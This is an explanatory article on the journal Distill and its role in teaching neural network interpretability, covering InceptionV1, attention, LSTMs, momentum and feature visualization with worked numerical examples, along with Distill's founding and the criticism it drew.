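# Distill and interactive articles as teaching texts for neural network interpretability

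## Neural networks, interpretability and the interactive article

An interactive article is a text whose figures the reader can operate, for example by moving a slider or hovering over a word. Between 2017 and 2021, the online journal Distill published such articles about machine learning, and many people learned from them how researchers look inside neural networks, the systems behind modern image recognition and chatbots. Readers need a few technical terms to follow these articles, most of which relate to two network designs: an image classifier from 2014 and the transformer, which today's language models use.

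### Neurons, layers and weights

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and outputs a single number, its activation. In the image networks studied in Distill, each neuron also replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 2 give 2×3 − 1×2 = 4, so its activation is 4. Inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, so its activation is 0. An earlier neuron excites a later one through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative weight.

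Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw input, each later layer receives activations from the layers before it, and the last layer produces the answer. A training algorithm, not an engineer, sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts every weight in whichever direction reduces the network's error on a set of examples. The trained network often works very well, but it consists of millions of numbers with no explanation of what they do.

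### An image classifier: InceptionV1

The network that Distill articles analyse most often is GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) and built it for a yearly contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". The contest provided about 1.2 million labelled training images. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights, about 6.8 million weights in all. Seven copies working together, each shown 144 croppings of every picture, won the contest. The right category was missing from their five best guesses for 6.67% of the images, compared with 10.07% for a single copy shown one cropping of each picture.

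InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, and a grid that detects a curve in the top left corner also detects that curve in the bottom right. All the copies of one neuron across the positions form a channel. Layer 4e, for instance, has 14 by 14 positions and 832 channels, which makes 163,072 activations. Distill's count of "around 10,000 unique neurons" in InceptionV1 must therefore include each channel only once, and in writing about this network "neuron" usually means "channel".

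"Inception" is the name of a building block that repeats through the network. *A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2018) explains that the block runs convolutions of several sizes side by side and stacks their results, so that one layer can recognise patterns of different sizes. In block 4e, 256 channels come from 1-by-1 convolutions, 320 from 3-by-3 and 128 from 5-by-5. The last 128 come from a branch that first keeps only the largest value in each small patch.

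The final layer produces 1,000 raw scores called logits, one per category, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are all positive and sum to one. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) treats a logit as a measure of how much evidence the network has found for a category, and a probability as how likely that category is once all the evidence is weighed.

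### Features, directions and attribution

Interpretability researchers want to know what a network's activations represent. Their basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network detects. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reported detectors for edges and curves in the early layers of InceptionV1, and for floppy ears and wheels in later layers. Chris Olah, its first author, worked on this research at Google, then OpenAI, then Anthropic.

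A single neuron or a mixture of neurons may represent a feature. A layer's activations can be treated as coordinates. Two neurons with activations 3 and 4 give the point (3, 4), and the 832 channels of layer 4e, read at one position, give a point with 832 coordinates. The space of all such points is activation space. A direction in it gives each neuron a fixed weight. The direction (0.6, 0.8) multiplies the first neuron's activation by 0.6 and the second's by 0.8, then adds the results, which at the point (3, 4) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The simplest directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each correspond to a single neuron.

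*Feature Visualization* adds a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and gets pictures of black-and-white mosaics. It makes the pictures with the method the article is named after, which starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step until a chosen neuron or direction activates strongly.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Unit 55 of layer 4e, for example, activates for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that these had no subtle trait in common, because the optimized images contained distinct whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. In 2017 *Feature Visualization* had listed cats, foxes and cars for the same unit, so a neuron's label depends partly on who is looking at the images. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings,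 the weight between them represents 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

Feature visualization shows what part of a network responds to in general. Attribution estimates which parts of a particular input caused a given activation or output. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which announced a Distill article of the same name, gives an example in which a viewer can see that the network detected a floppy ear and how much the ear raised the probability of the label "labrador retriever". Suppose the labrador logit were twice the ear activation plus the snout activation. With an ear activation of 3 and a snout activation of 1, the logit would be 7, and the ear would account for 6 of it. In a real network, the ear's effect passes through several more layers,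 where other activations determine whether a given neuron drops to zero, so attribution methods only give estimates and can disagree.

When these articles came out, researchers disagreed about whether meaningful features exist. Some considered the existence of interpretable neurons almost trivial. Others thought that networks mostly pick up texture and local patterns, and that people had misread the neurons that seemed to detect objects. Olah and colleagues based their own view on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, but still presented it as speculative.

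### Transformers and attention

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the paper's standard model), and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and other layers process each token separately. To predict the next token, the model turns the final vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities.

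Attention is a weighted average. For each token the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query with every token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum, known as a dot product, is large when query and key match. The model divides each sum by the square root of the key's length, applies softmax to get the attention weights, and averages the value vectors using those weights. Vaswani and colleagues wrote all this in one line:

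Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key.

This example updates "sat" in the three tokens "The cat sat", using invented numbers and vectors shorter than real ones. The query for "sat" is (2, 0, 1, 0). Keys have four numbers, so the divisor is √4 = 2.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | *e* to that power | Attention weight | Value |
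|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| sat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (10, 10) |

The fifth column adds up to 11.11. Dividing each entry by that total gives the weights, which sum to one. The first number of the output is 0.09×10 + 0.67×0 + 0.24×10 = 3.3, and the second is 0.09×0 + 0.67×10 + 0.24×10 = 9.1. So the new vector for "sat" is (3.3, 9.1), and "cat" has about two thirds of the weight.

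If the sentence continued with "down", that word would get no weight here. A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to that token in advance, so the designers set the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

Each transformer layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, and each head learns its own way of producing queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. They also remarked that attention might make models more interpretable, since anyone can inspect the attention weights. Researchers have argued ever since about how much those weights explain.

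### Mechanistic interpretability

The most ambitious programme in this field is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a trained network into algorithms that people can understand. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The motivation was that developers and users keep discovering abilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training, and that understanding the internal computation might reveal them sooner.

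An attribution method can stop at highlighting part of a photograph, but a mechanistic explanation of the ear detector also has to use the weights to show which earlier neurons feed it and which of those inhibit it. Researchers call a set of features and the weights that connect them a circuit. Olah and colleagues pointed out that a claim to understand a circuit can be tested and proved wrong, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what changes when its weights are edited.

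### What makes a text interactive

In the 2021 dissertation *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, Conlen describes interactive articles as narrative text combined with interactive graphics and computational simulations. Much of the thinking behind them goes back to the designer Bret Victor. In *Explorable Explanations* (2011), Victor described active readers as people who question assumptions and try out alternatives, and complained that books and web pages give them nothing to work with.

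One of the essay's examples is a California ballot proposal to add $18 to the yearly car registration fee and spend the money on state parks. In Victor's version, the reader can drag the $18 up or down, change who pays it and change the price of park admission. The paragraph below then updates to show the revenue, the attendance and whether the parks would stay open. On paper, a reader who wondered why the fee was $18 would have to do the research.

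Another example lets readers adjust the settings in a textbook description of a digital audio filter. By changing them, readers find that the filter becomes unstable in some ranges and that the textbook's formula for the cutoff frequency is only an approximation. The essay also shows a passage in which readers can look up any phrase on the spot, and so discover that Texas and Iowa had overtaken California in wind power since the passage was written.

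Victor required that the text work for someone who never touches the figures and that the author still guide the reader, since a widget that leaves people to figure things out for themselves is not an explanation. The attention table above is static, so it shows only one setting. With a slider on the score for "cat", a reader could lower it from 4 to 2 and watch the weights change from 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. The articles in Distill worked much like this. Google Research's blog post announcing *Feature Visualization* invited readers to add pairs of neurons together and see the result.

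In a postscript from February 2024, Victor recommended Distill but observed that "explorable explanation" had come to mean any article with interactive pictures, and that nearly all such articles teach. The original idea was an argument based on models that a sceptical reader could open, change and use to rebut the author. The distinction is fair, since a reader who drags a slider in a lesson on neural networks usually learns what the author already knows.

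### Teaching texts and research reports

A research report has to convince specialists that a result is new and sound. Vaswani and colleagues explain attention in a few paragraphs and a formula, then argue for the transformer by comparing its translation scores and training compute with those of rival systems. A newcomer needs other things, such as a worked example and terms introduced in a sensible order. Neel Nanda writes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that papers in mechanistic interpretability are fairly well written but were not designed to introduce anyone to the field.

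Distill's founders, Olah and Carter, offered an explanation for why this gap persists in *Research Debt* (2017), published in the journal itself. They argued that fields accumulate badly digested ideas, much as programmers accumulate hasty code, and that this makes learning harder for every newcomer. They used the term "interpretive labour" for the effort of getting an idea across, which author and reader share. The author explains the idea once, but each reader has to work to understand it. In a group where each person explains one idea and studies everyone else's, the effort per person is roughly *a* + *bN*, where *a* is the effort of explaining, *b* the effort of understanding one other person's idea, and *N* the number of people. If explaining takes 10 hours, understanding takes 2, and there are 50 colleagues, each person spends 110 hours. If everyone spends 20 hours on explaining and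 this halves the time needed to understand, the total falls to 70 hours each.

They called the remedy distillation and insisted that it is research in its own right, since a good explanation often changes the idea and can take as much effort as the discovery. Scientific careers did not reward this work, and they meant their journal to help with that. Because Distill treats explanation as research, the line between teaching text and research report is blurry in its articles. *Feature Visualization*, for example, surveys earlier methods for a general reader and also introduces technical improvements.

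### A short chronology

- **2014:** Olah begins publishing illustrated blog posts that explain neural networks.
- **March 2017:** Distill launches, and *Research Debt* appears in it on 22 March.
- **November 2017:** *Feature Visualization* appears. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* follows in March 2018.
- **10 March 2020:** *Zoom In* opens Distill's Circuits thread, a growing series of short articles and comments on one research topic, which runs until April 2021.
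- **2021:** Distill goes on hiatus.
- **22 December 2021:** Anthropic's researchers publish *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on a site of their own, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, whose home page lists the Distill series as its beginning.
- **6 July 2026:** The site is still active. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of its feed, lists a new article on that date.

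## Blog posts that taught neural networks, and the founding of Distill, 2014 to 2017

Before Distill existed, many people learned how neural networks work from personal blogs. Three posts were especially widely read, and some courses still assign them. Chris Olah wrote two, and Andrej Karpathy, then at Stanford University, wrote the third. According to *Research Debt*, over 100,000 people read Olah's average post, so saving each reader one second would save about 30 hours in all.

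### A disc inside a ring

*Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) opens with the problem that a well-trained network gives good results but it is hard to tell how. To make this easier, Olah studied networks with only a few neurons per layer. A layer of two neurons turns each example into a point on a plane, so one picture can show what the layer does to every example.

One example in the post is a disc of points from one class inside a ring of points from another. A network whose layers are all two units wide cannot separate the two classes, however many layers it has.

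The last layer of such a network classifies points by drawing a straight line across the plane, with one class on each side. If the whole disc is on one side of a line, a path from any point in the disc directly away from the line stays on that side. The path must cross the ring, because the ring surrounds the disc, so part of the ring is on the same side as the disc. No straight line can therefore separate the two classes if the ring still surrounds the disc when the points reach the last layer.

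The earlier layers cannot change that. Each one multiplies the point by a grid of weights, adds a shift, and applies tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and keeps the numbers in order. The multiplication can usually be undone, and the layer then stretches, turns and bends the plane without tearing it or merging any two points, so the ring still surrounds the disc. Topologists call such a map a homeomorphism. If the multiplication cannot be undone, the layer flattens the plane onto a line or a single point. Any line through the disc also passes through the ring, so some disc points and some ring points land in the same place, and no later layer can separate them.

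One layer with a third unit solves the problem. Suppose the disc has radius 1 and the ring lies between radius 3 and radius 4. An equilateral triangle with its sides 1.25 from the centre fits between the disc and the ring, since its corners are 2.5 from the centre. Each side of the triangle gets its own unit, with weights so large that the unit outputs almost −1 on the inner side of that line and almost +1 beyond it. For a disc point, the three outputs add up to about −3. Every ring point lies beyond at least one side, so its total is about −1 or more. The last layer only has to check whether the total is above −2.

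The proof applies to a complete ring. A training set has finitely many points, so a narrow network may classify every training example correctly by pulling the disc out through a gap between ring points. It would then misclassify new points that fall in the gap.

*A Topological Framework for Deep Learning* (2020) credits the post with the earliest hints of the paper's approach that its authors know of. In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) measured how the shape of two classes changes from layer to layer in networks with almost no errors. They found that the layers steadily simplify the shape, and that networks using ReLU, which glues points together, simplify it faster than networks using tanh. In May 2025, in an online discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an essay based on the post, Olah wrote that a decade of effort on topology had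 brought little progress, and that treating features as directions and studying circuits had worked much better.

### How an LSTM remembers

The other two posts, both from 2015, are about recurrent networks, which most language systems used before the transformer. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. At step *t* it combines the current input, xₜ, with its previous output, hₜ₋₁, to produce a new output, hₜ. *Understanding LSTM Networks* (Olah, 2015) first draws this as a loop and then unrolls it into a chain of identical copies of the network, each passing its output to the next.

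Olah then illustrates the difficulty with two sentences. To guess the last word of "the clouds are in the sky", a network needs only the nearby words. To guess the last word of "I grew up in France… I speak fluent French", it needs the word "France" from much further back, and in practice ordinary recurrent networks do not learn to make such long connections. Olah refers readers to older papers for the reasons. The main one is that an ordinary recurrent network rewrites its whole memory at every step. If each rewrite keeps half of an old signal, less than a millionth of the signal is left after 20 steps.

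The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second memory called the cell state, Cₜ. Olah compares it to a conveyor belt that runs down the whole chain with only minor changes. Gates control those changes. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network multiplies with another list, so 0 blocks an entry and 1 lets it through. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), produces these numbers.

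The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state to keep:

fₜ = σ(W_f · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f)

Here [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] is the previous output and the current input joined into one list, and W_f and b_f are weights that the network learns. The input gate sets how much new information to add, and a tanh layer proposes what that information should be:

iₜ = σ(W_i · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_i)

C̃ₜ = tanh(W_C · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_C)

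The network then updates the cell state, entry by entry:

Cₜ = fₜ × Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × C̃ₜ

Finally, the output gate sets how much of the cell state to pass on:

oₜ = σ(W_o · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_o)

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(Cₜ)

Olah explains each gate using the example of a language model that tracks the current subject. When a new subject appears, the forget gate clears the old subject's gender, the input gate lets in the new subject's gender, and the output gate might pass on whether the subject is singular or plural, since the form of the next verb depends on it.

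A cell that stores a single number is enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, which uses invented weights, a negative cell state means a singular subject and a positive one means a plural subject. After "The cat slept while the", the cell state is −0.8 and the previous output is −0.5. The next word is "dogs". The input is 1 for a plural noun and 0 for a word that is not a noun.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
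|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | σ(−5×1 + 3) = σ(−2) | 0.12 |
| Input gate | σ(5×1 − 3) = σ(2) | 0.88 |
| Proposed value | tanh(1×(−0.5) + 2×1) = tanh(1.5) | 0.91 |
| New cell state | 0.12×(−0.8) + 0.88×0.91 | 0.70 |
| Output gate | σ(2×(−0.5) + 2×1) = σ(1) | 0.73 |
| New output | 0.73 × tanh(0.70) | 0.44 |

The cell state has flipped from singular to plural. If the next word is "often", the input is 0. The forget gate is then σ(3) = 0.95, the input gate is σ(−3) = 0.05 and the proposed value is tanh(0.44) = 0.41. The new cell state is 0.95×0.70 + 0.05×0.41 = 0.69, barely changed from 0.70, so the model still has the subject stored as plural when it reaches the verb. With a forget gate of 0.95 at every step, 36% of a signal remains after 20 steps.

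The post teaches through the order of its pictures and has no sliders. Readers first see the complete diagram, with Olah's advice not to worry about the details, and then walk through it one step at a time. The running example is a language model that tracks the current subject. Pink circles always stand for arithmetic and yellow boxes for learned layers. Olah had practised the explanation in two seminar series before writing the post. *Minimal character based LSTM implementation*, a programming tutorial, recommends the post for its diagrams.

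Olah also covers variants such as the gated recurrent unit, which merges the forget and input gates into one. Olah cites a comparison in which the popular variants performed about equally well.

### Predicting one character at a time

Olah left discussion of what recurrent networks can achieve to Karpathy (2015), whose post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* describes training them to write text one character at a time. The network learns to predict the next character. In an example with the word "hello" and an alphabet of only h, e, l and o, the network reads "h" and should give a high probability to "e", then reads "e" and should expect "l". After the first "l" the right answer is another "l", but after the second it is "o". Because the input is the same both times, the network can only get both right by using its memory of earlier characters.

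To generate text, the trained network assigns a probability to each possible next character, a program picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the network reads that character as its next input. Karpathy trained such networks on texts including Shakespeare's works and the Linux source code. The Linux model wrote code with plausible comments, indentation and brackets, but the code did not make sense as a program. Nobody had given the model any rules of grammar or programming, or even a list of words. Karpathy also published his code so that readers could repeat the experiments on their own texts.

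The part of the post closest to Distill's later work looks at individual memory cells. Karpathy coloured each character of a text by how active one chosen cell was when the network read it. One cell was active inside quotation marks and inactive outside them. This helps the network predict the next character, because a closing quotation mark is likely only if an earlier one opened the quotation, perhaps hundreds of characters before. An LSTM can track a quotation by opening its input gate at the first quotation mark, keeping its forget gate near 1 throughout the quotation, and then lowering that gate towards 0 at the closing mark.

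Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, studied these cells more systematically. They found others that tracked line length and brackets, but a large share of cells had no readable pattern. They also compared LSTMs with simpler models that see only a fixed number of preceding characters, and traced the LSTMs' advantage to long-range structure of this kind. The coloured text shows only that a cell's activity correlates with quotation marks. Showing that the network relies on the cell to close them would require changing the cell and observing the predictions.

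### What has dated

Both 2015 posts describe recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced in most language work. A recurrent network processes tokens one at a time and has to compress everything it has processed into a fixed-size memory. A transformer uses attention to access every earlier token directly, and it can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. Olah's post ends by reporting a common opinion among researchers that attention would be the next big step. That turned out to be right, although Olah described attention as an addition to recurrent networks, and two years later Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence altogether.

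Thomas (2025), in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, read Karpathy's post as history, having already learned from a textbook how current models work. The details of the network are out of date, and most language models now read tokens instead of single characters. But the training task is still to predict what comes next, and a chatbot still writes by feeding its own output back in as input. The three posts also show two limits of the blog format. Readers could not change the numbers in Olah's diagrams, and the posts earned their authors little formal academic credit.

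### The founding of Distill

Distill was an attempt to fix both. It published its first articles informally in September 2016, which is why Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* lists the first issue as "Vol 1, Issue 9". Its official launch was on 20 March 2017. Its founding editors were Olah and Shan Carter, a software engineer who worked with Olah at Google Brain, Google's AI research group. By the launch, Distill had already published articles on attention, on neural networks that generate handwriting, and on t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

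In *Distill*, a post on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) argued that researchers who made interactive figures had nowhere to publish them, because traditional journals could not. Their work therefore did not count as a real academic contribution, and they did not get the support academia gives to work that does. Some got around this by writing what Distill called "proxy papers", ordinary papers written to earn credit for work that existed in another form. A journal would solve the problem by giving explanations the outward signs of a publication. Nielsen (2017), in a launch post also titled *Distill*, listed a serial number, registration with the citation service CrossRef and an entry in Google Scholar. The editors gave up the belief that a journal would solve the problem in 2021, when they wrote that institutions open to such work accepted it wherever it appeared and that the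 others had not changed their minds (Distill, 2021).

*Research Debt*, published two days after Distill's launch, is the fullest statement of the founders' thinking. Olah and Carter compare a research field to a mountain that each generation climbs and then makes taller for the next. They see much of the climb as debt that people could reduce by building paths and staircases, though researchers tend to treat it as a rite of passage. When a field grows too large for its members to follow one another's work, they specialise, and the field fragments.

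In the essay, Olah and Carter also considered why so few researchers write good explanations. In their experience, plenty of people wanted to explain things but lacked a career path, places to learn and examples to follow. Some researchers may want their work to look difficult, but Olah and Carter did not think this was the main cause. They doubted that a textbook would solve the problem, because one person cannot polish every idea in a field. They also rejected hiring less skilled writers, because explaining takes as much creativity and understanding as new research. They based these claims on their own experience and allowed that other fields might be different.

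Several of the main AI research groups of the time backed Distill. Google Brain employed the editors, and OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator, supported the launch. Michael Nielsen of YC Research joined the steering committee, as did Karpathy, by then at OpenAI (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017, in OpenAI's post *Distill*), and Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind (Mohamed and King, 2017, in DeepMind's post *Distill*).

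Distill also planned a prize, with yearly awards of about $10,000 each for clear explanations of machine learning published anywhere. Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy together contributed $125,000. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* (2017) explains its $25,000 share. Open Philanthropy hoped that a habit of understanding systems deeply would make undesirable side effects less likely, and that the prize would introduce it to clear-thinking researchers who might take an interest in the risks of advanced AI. It estimated only a 10% chance that the prize would fail without its help.

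By August 2018 Distill had received 59 submissions for its prize but had not awarded it. Its editors (2018) blamed their own perfectionism and the lack of a good way to judge some submissions, which were lecture series many hours long. They aimed to choose a winner by that Thanksgiving, but the prize's page lists none.

The third part of the plan was a set of tools. Authors wrote their articles as web pages using Distill's template, which handled the layout and standard academic features and let them build any figure they liked. The template is open source, so people could use it outside the journal. Review took place on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss changes. Distill published each article's files and reviewers' comments along with it, and anyone could republish the text and diagrams with credit. The journal accepted new research, explanations, commentary and unusual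 items such as datasets. It set no word limit, and warned authors that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours.

### A momentum slider

Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works*, from April 2017, shows what the format could do. It is about gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting the weights *w* step by step to reduce the error *f*:

w ← w − α∇f(w)

The gradient ∇f(w) points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is the step size. Momentum adds a running memory *z* of past gradients:

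z ← βz + ∇f(w)

w ← w − αz

If β is 0, this is ordinary gradient descent, and if β is 0.99, each step keeps 99% of the previous *z*. A popular story compares gradient descent to a man walking downhill and momentum to a heavy ball rolling down the same hill. Goh thinks the story is right but leaves out important behaviour, and studies a simple bowl-shaped error instead.

Such a bowl can be steep in one direction and almost flat in another. If λ is the curvature in a given direction and α is the step size, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance in that direction by 1 − αλ. A smaller factor means faster progress, and a factor of 1 means none. Sliders at the top of the article set the step size and momentum, which start at 0.02 and 0.99. In a later figure, Goh uses three directions with λ equal to 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With a step size of 0.02, these directions have the following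 factors.

| Curvature λ | Factor per step, β = 0 | Factor per step, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

With the momentum slider at 0, the error disappears quickly in the steep direction but hardly shrinks in the flat one, where 90% remains after 500 steps. With the slider at 0.99, less than a tenth remains in the flat direction, but the steep direction is slower than before, and the path overshoots and swings back and forth. Momentum has made all three directions progress at the same rate, which a reader who pictures a heavy ball would not expect.

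A reader who moves the step-size slider instead finds the point where training breaks down. Gradient descent converges only if αλ, the step size times the curvature, is below 2. With momentum the limit rises to 2 + 2β, or 3.98 when β is 0.99. Goh also calculates the best settings for both methods. When the steepest curvature is 100 times the flattest, these settings shrink the error by a factor of 0.98 per step for gradient descent and 0.82 for momentum. In the long run, a tenfold reduction therefore takes about 115 steps with gradient descent and about 11 with momentum. Because calculating the best settings requires knowing the largest and smallest curvature, Goh advises setting β close to 1 in practice and then finding the highest step size that still works.

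Distill's editors believed that a good interface to an idea can also teach its author something. They reported that building this figure exposed gaps in Goh's thinking, particularly about how momentum evens out the different directions. This is one case, reported by the journal that published the figure, but it supports the claim in *Research Debt* that explaining can be a form of research.

### The charge of a house journal

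The best-known outside criticism came fifteen months after the launch. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive who had founded the blog The Scholarly Kitchen, asked there in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018) whether Distill was independent, as its founders had said. Anderson found no record of it as a separate legal entity, and Google owned its web domain. Of the 26 authors Anderson counted, 21 worked at Google and 12 had been editors of the journal, though those 12 were three people counted once per article: Olah six times, Carter five times and Arvind Satyanarayan once. Distill's prize had not been awarded, and the editors did not answer Anderson's emails. Anderson was tempted to call Distill a "corporate vanity journal", though one with interesting elements, and urged it to separate from Google.

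The figures do show a very small circle with one dominant employer. Anderson guessed, without direct evidence, that Google stayed silent because admitting to being a publisher would expose it to legal liability. Anderson also did not show that any particular article had received lenient treatment, and outsiders could check for this in the public reviews, which Anderson found intriguing.

Two months later Distill's editors conceded part of the point without mentioning the criticism. They wrote that social ties within a small community often created conflicts of interest, and they set up procedures for choosing independent acting editors. They had published only 12 papers but reported over a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. They admitted that mentoring authors took 20 to 80 hours of volunteer time per article and had left them badly overstretched.

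## Feature Visualization and The Building Blocks of Interpretability, 2017 to 2019, and later tests of the method

In 2015, researchers at Google produced psychedelic pictures while trying to find out how neural networks recognise images. They released the code as DeepDream, which grew into what Google later described as a small art movement. Olah and colleagues kept working on the original question and published their answers in three Distill articles: *Feature Visualization*, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and, in March 2019, an article on "activation atlases". The manuscript of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning has a chapter also titled *Feature Visualization*, which reuses many pictures from the 2017 article of that name and recommends the first two articles. From 2020 on, other researchers tested how much such pictures help people understand a network.

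### Making a picture by following a gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit the images. Feature visualization keeps the trained weights fixed and adjusts the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes one step of the method as

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here x is the image, f is the activation of the chosen part of the network, and η is the step size. The gradient ∂f/∂x has one entry for each number in the image, which gives the rate at which the activation changes as that number increases. The update is gradient descent with a plus sign, because the goal is to raise the activation rather than lower an error.

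If a neuron has weights 2 and −1 on two pixels, and both pixels start at 0.1, its activation is 0.1 and the gradient is (2, −1). With a step size of 0.1, the first step changes the pixels to 0.3 and 0 and raises the activation to 0.6. The second changes them to 0.5 and −0.1 and raises it to 1.1. An image for InceptionV1 has 150,528 numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. The gradient changes as neurons in earlier layers switch on and off, so the program recalculates it at every step. Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps, starting from random noise.

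The program needs an objective, the quantity it tries to increase. The article lists five.

| Objective | What the program increases |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
| Channel | One channel's activation across all positions |
| Layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all activations in a layer |
| Class logit | The score for one category before softmax |
| Class probability | The probability of one category after softmax |

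Most of the article's pictures use the channel objective. For pictures of a whole category, optimizing the logit gave better-looking results than optimizing the probability. The usual explanation is that a program can raise a category's probability by making the other categories less likely. If two categories both have a logit of 1, each has a probability of 50%. Raising the target's logit to 3 brings its probability to 88%, but so does lowering the other logit to −1, which adds no evidence for the target. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also thought softmax might simply make the optimization harder.

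A simpler approach is to search the training set for photographs that strongly activate the neuron. But dog eyes in photographs nearly always appear with dog faces, so the photographs may not show which of the two activates the neuron. "Feature Visualization" (2017) argues that optimization separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them, since an optimized image need not include a face if an eye is enough. Later experiments tested this claim directly.

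### Noise and how to suppress it

The plain method works poorly because it produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to layers that skip positions. If a grid three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two placements of the grid and the others under only one. The gradient is therefore stronger at the pixels covered twice, which produces a checkerboard pattern. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not claim to understand the noise fully, but they noted that it seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network.

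Researchers suppress the noise by restricting the image, which they call regularization. The article sorts their methods into three families.

- **Frequency penalization** punishes differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step. The total difference along a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 is 3, while for 0, 0, 1, 1 it is 1, so the penalty favours the second row. But the second row contains a genuine edge, and the method penalizes that too.
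- **Transformation robustness** randomly shifts, rotates and scales the image before each step. Noise that depends on the exact alignment of pixels stops working when the image moves slightly. The article's recipe shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.
- **Learned priors** use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the picture realistic. The results look most like photographs, but nobody can easily tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

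Stronger regularization produces more natural pictures but increases the risk of misleading correlations. The results range from noise, with no regularization, to ordinary photographs from the training set.

The article's main technical contribution is to change the quantities that the program adjusts. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so changing a single pixel rarely looks natural. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The strengths of these waves are much less correlated than pixel values. The program adjusts these strengths instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that fine and broad waves have equal energy in typical photographs. It also removes the correlation between colours.

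The rescaling slows the growth of noise. For each wave, the program adjusts a number *u*, and the wave's strength is *s* times *u*, where *s* is small for waves that are weak in photographs. The gradient for *u* is then *s* times the gradient for the strength, and any change in *u* is multiplied by *s* again when it changes the strength. Plain gradient ascent therefore changes the wave's strength *s*² times as fast as it would without the rescaling. A fine wave with *s* = 0.1 grows 100 times more slowly than a broad wave with *s* = 1, so broad shapes form first.

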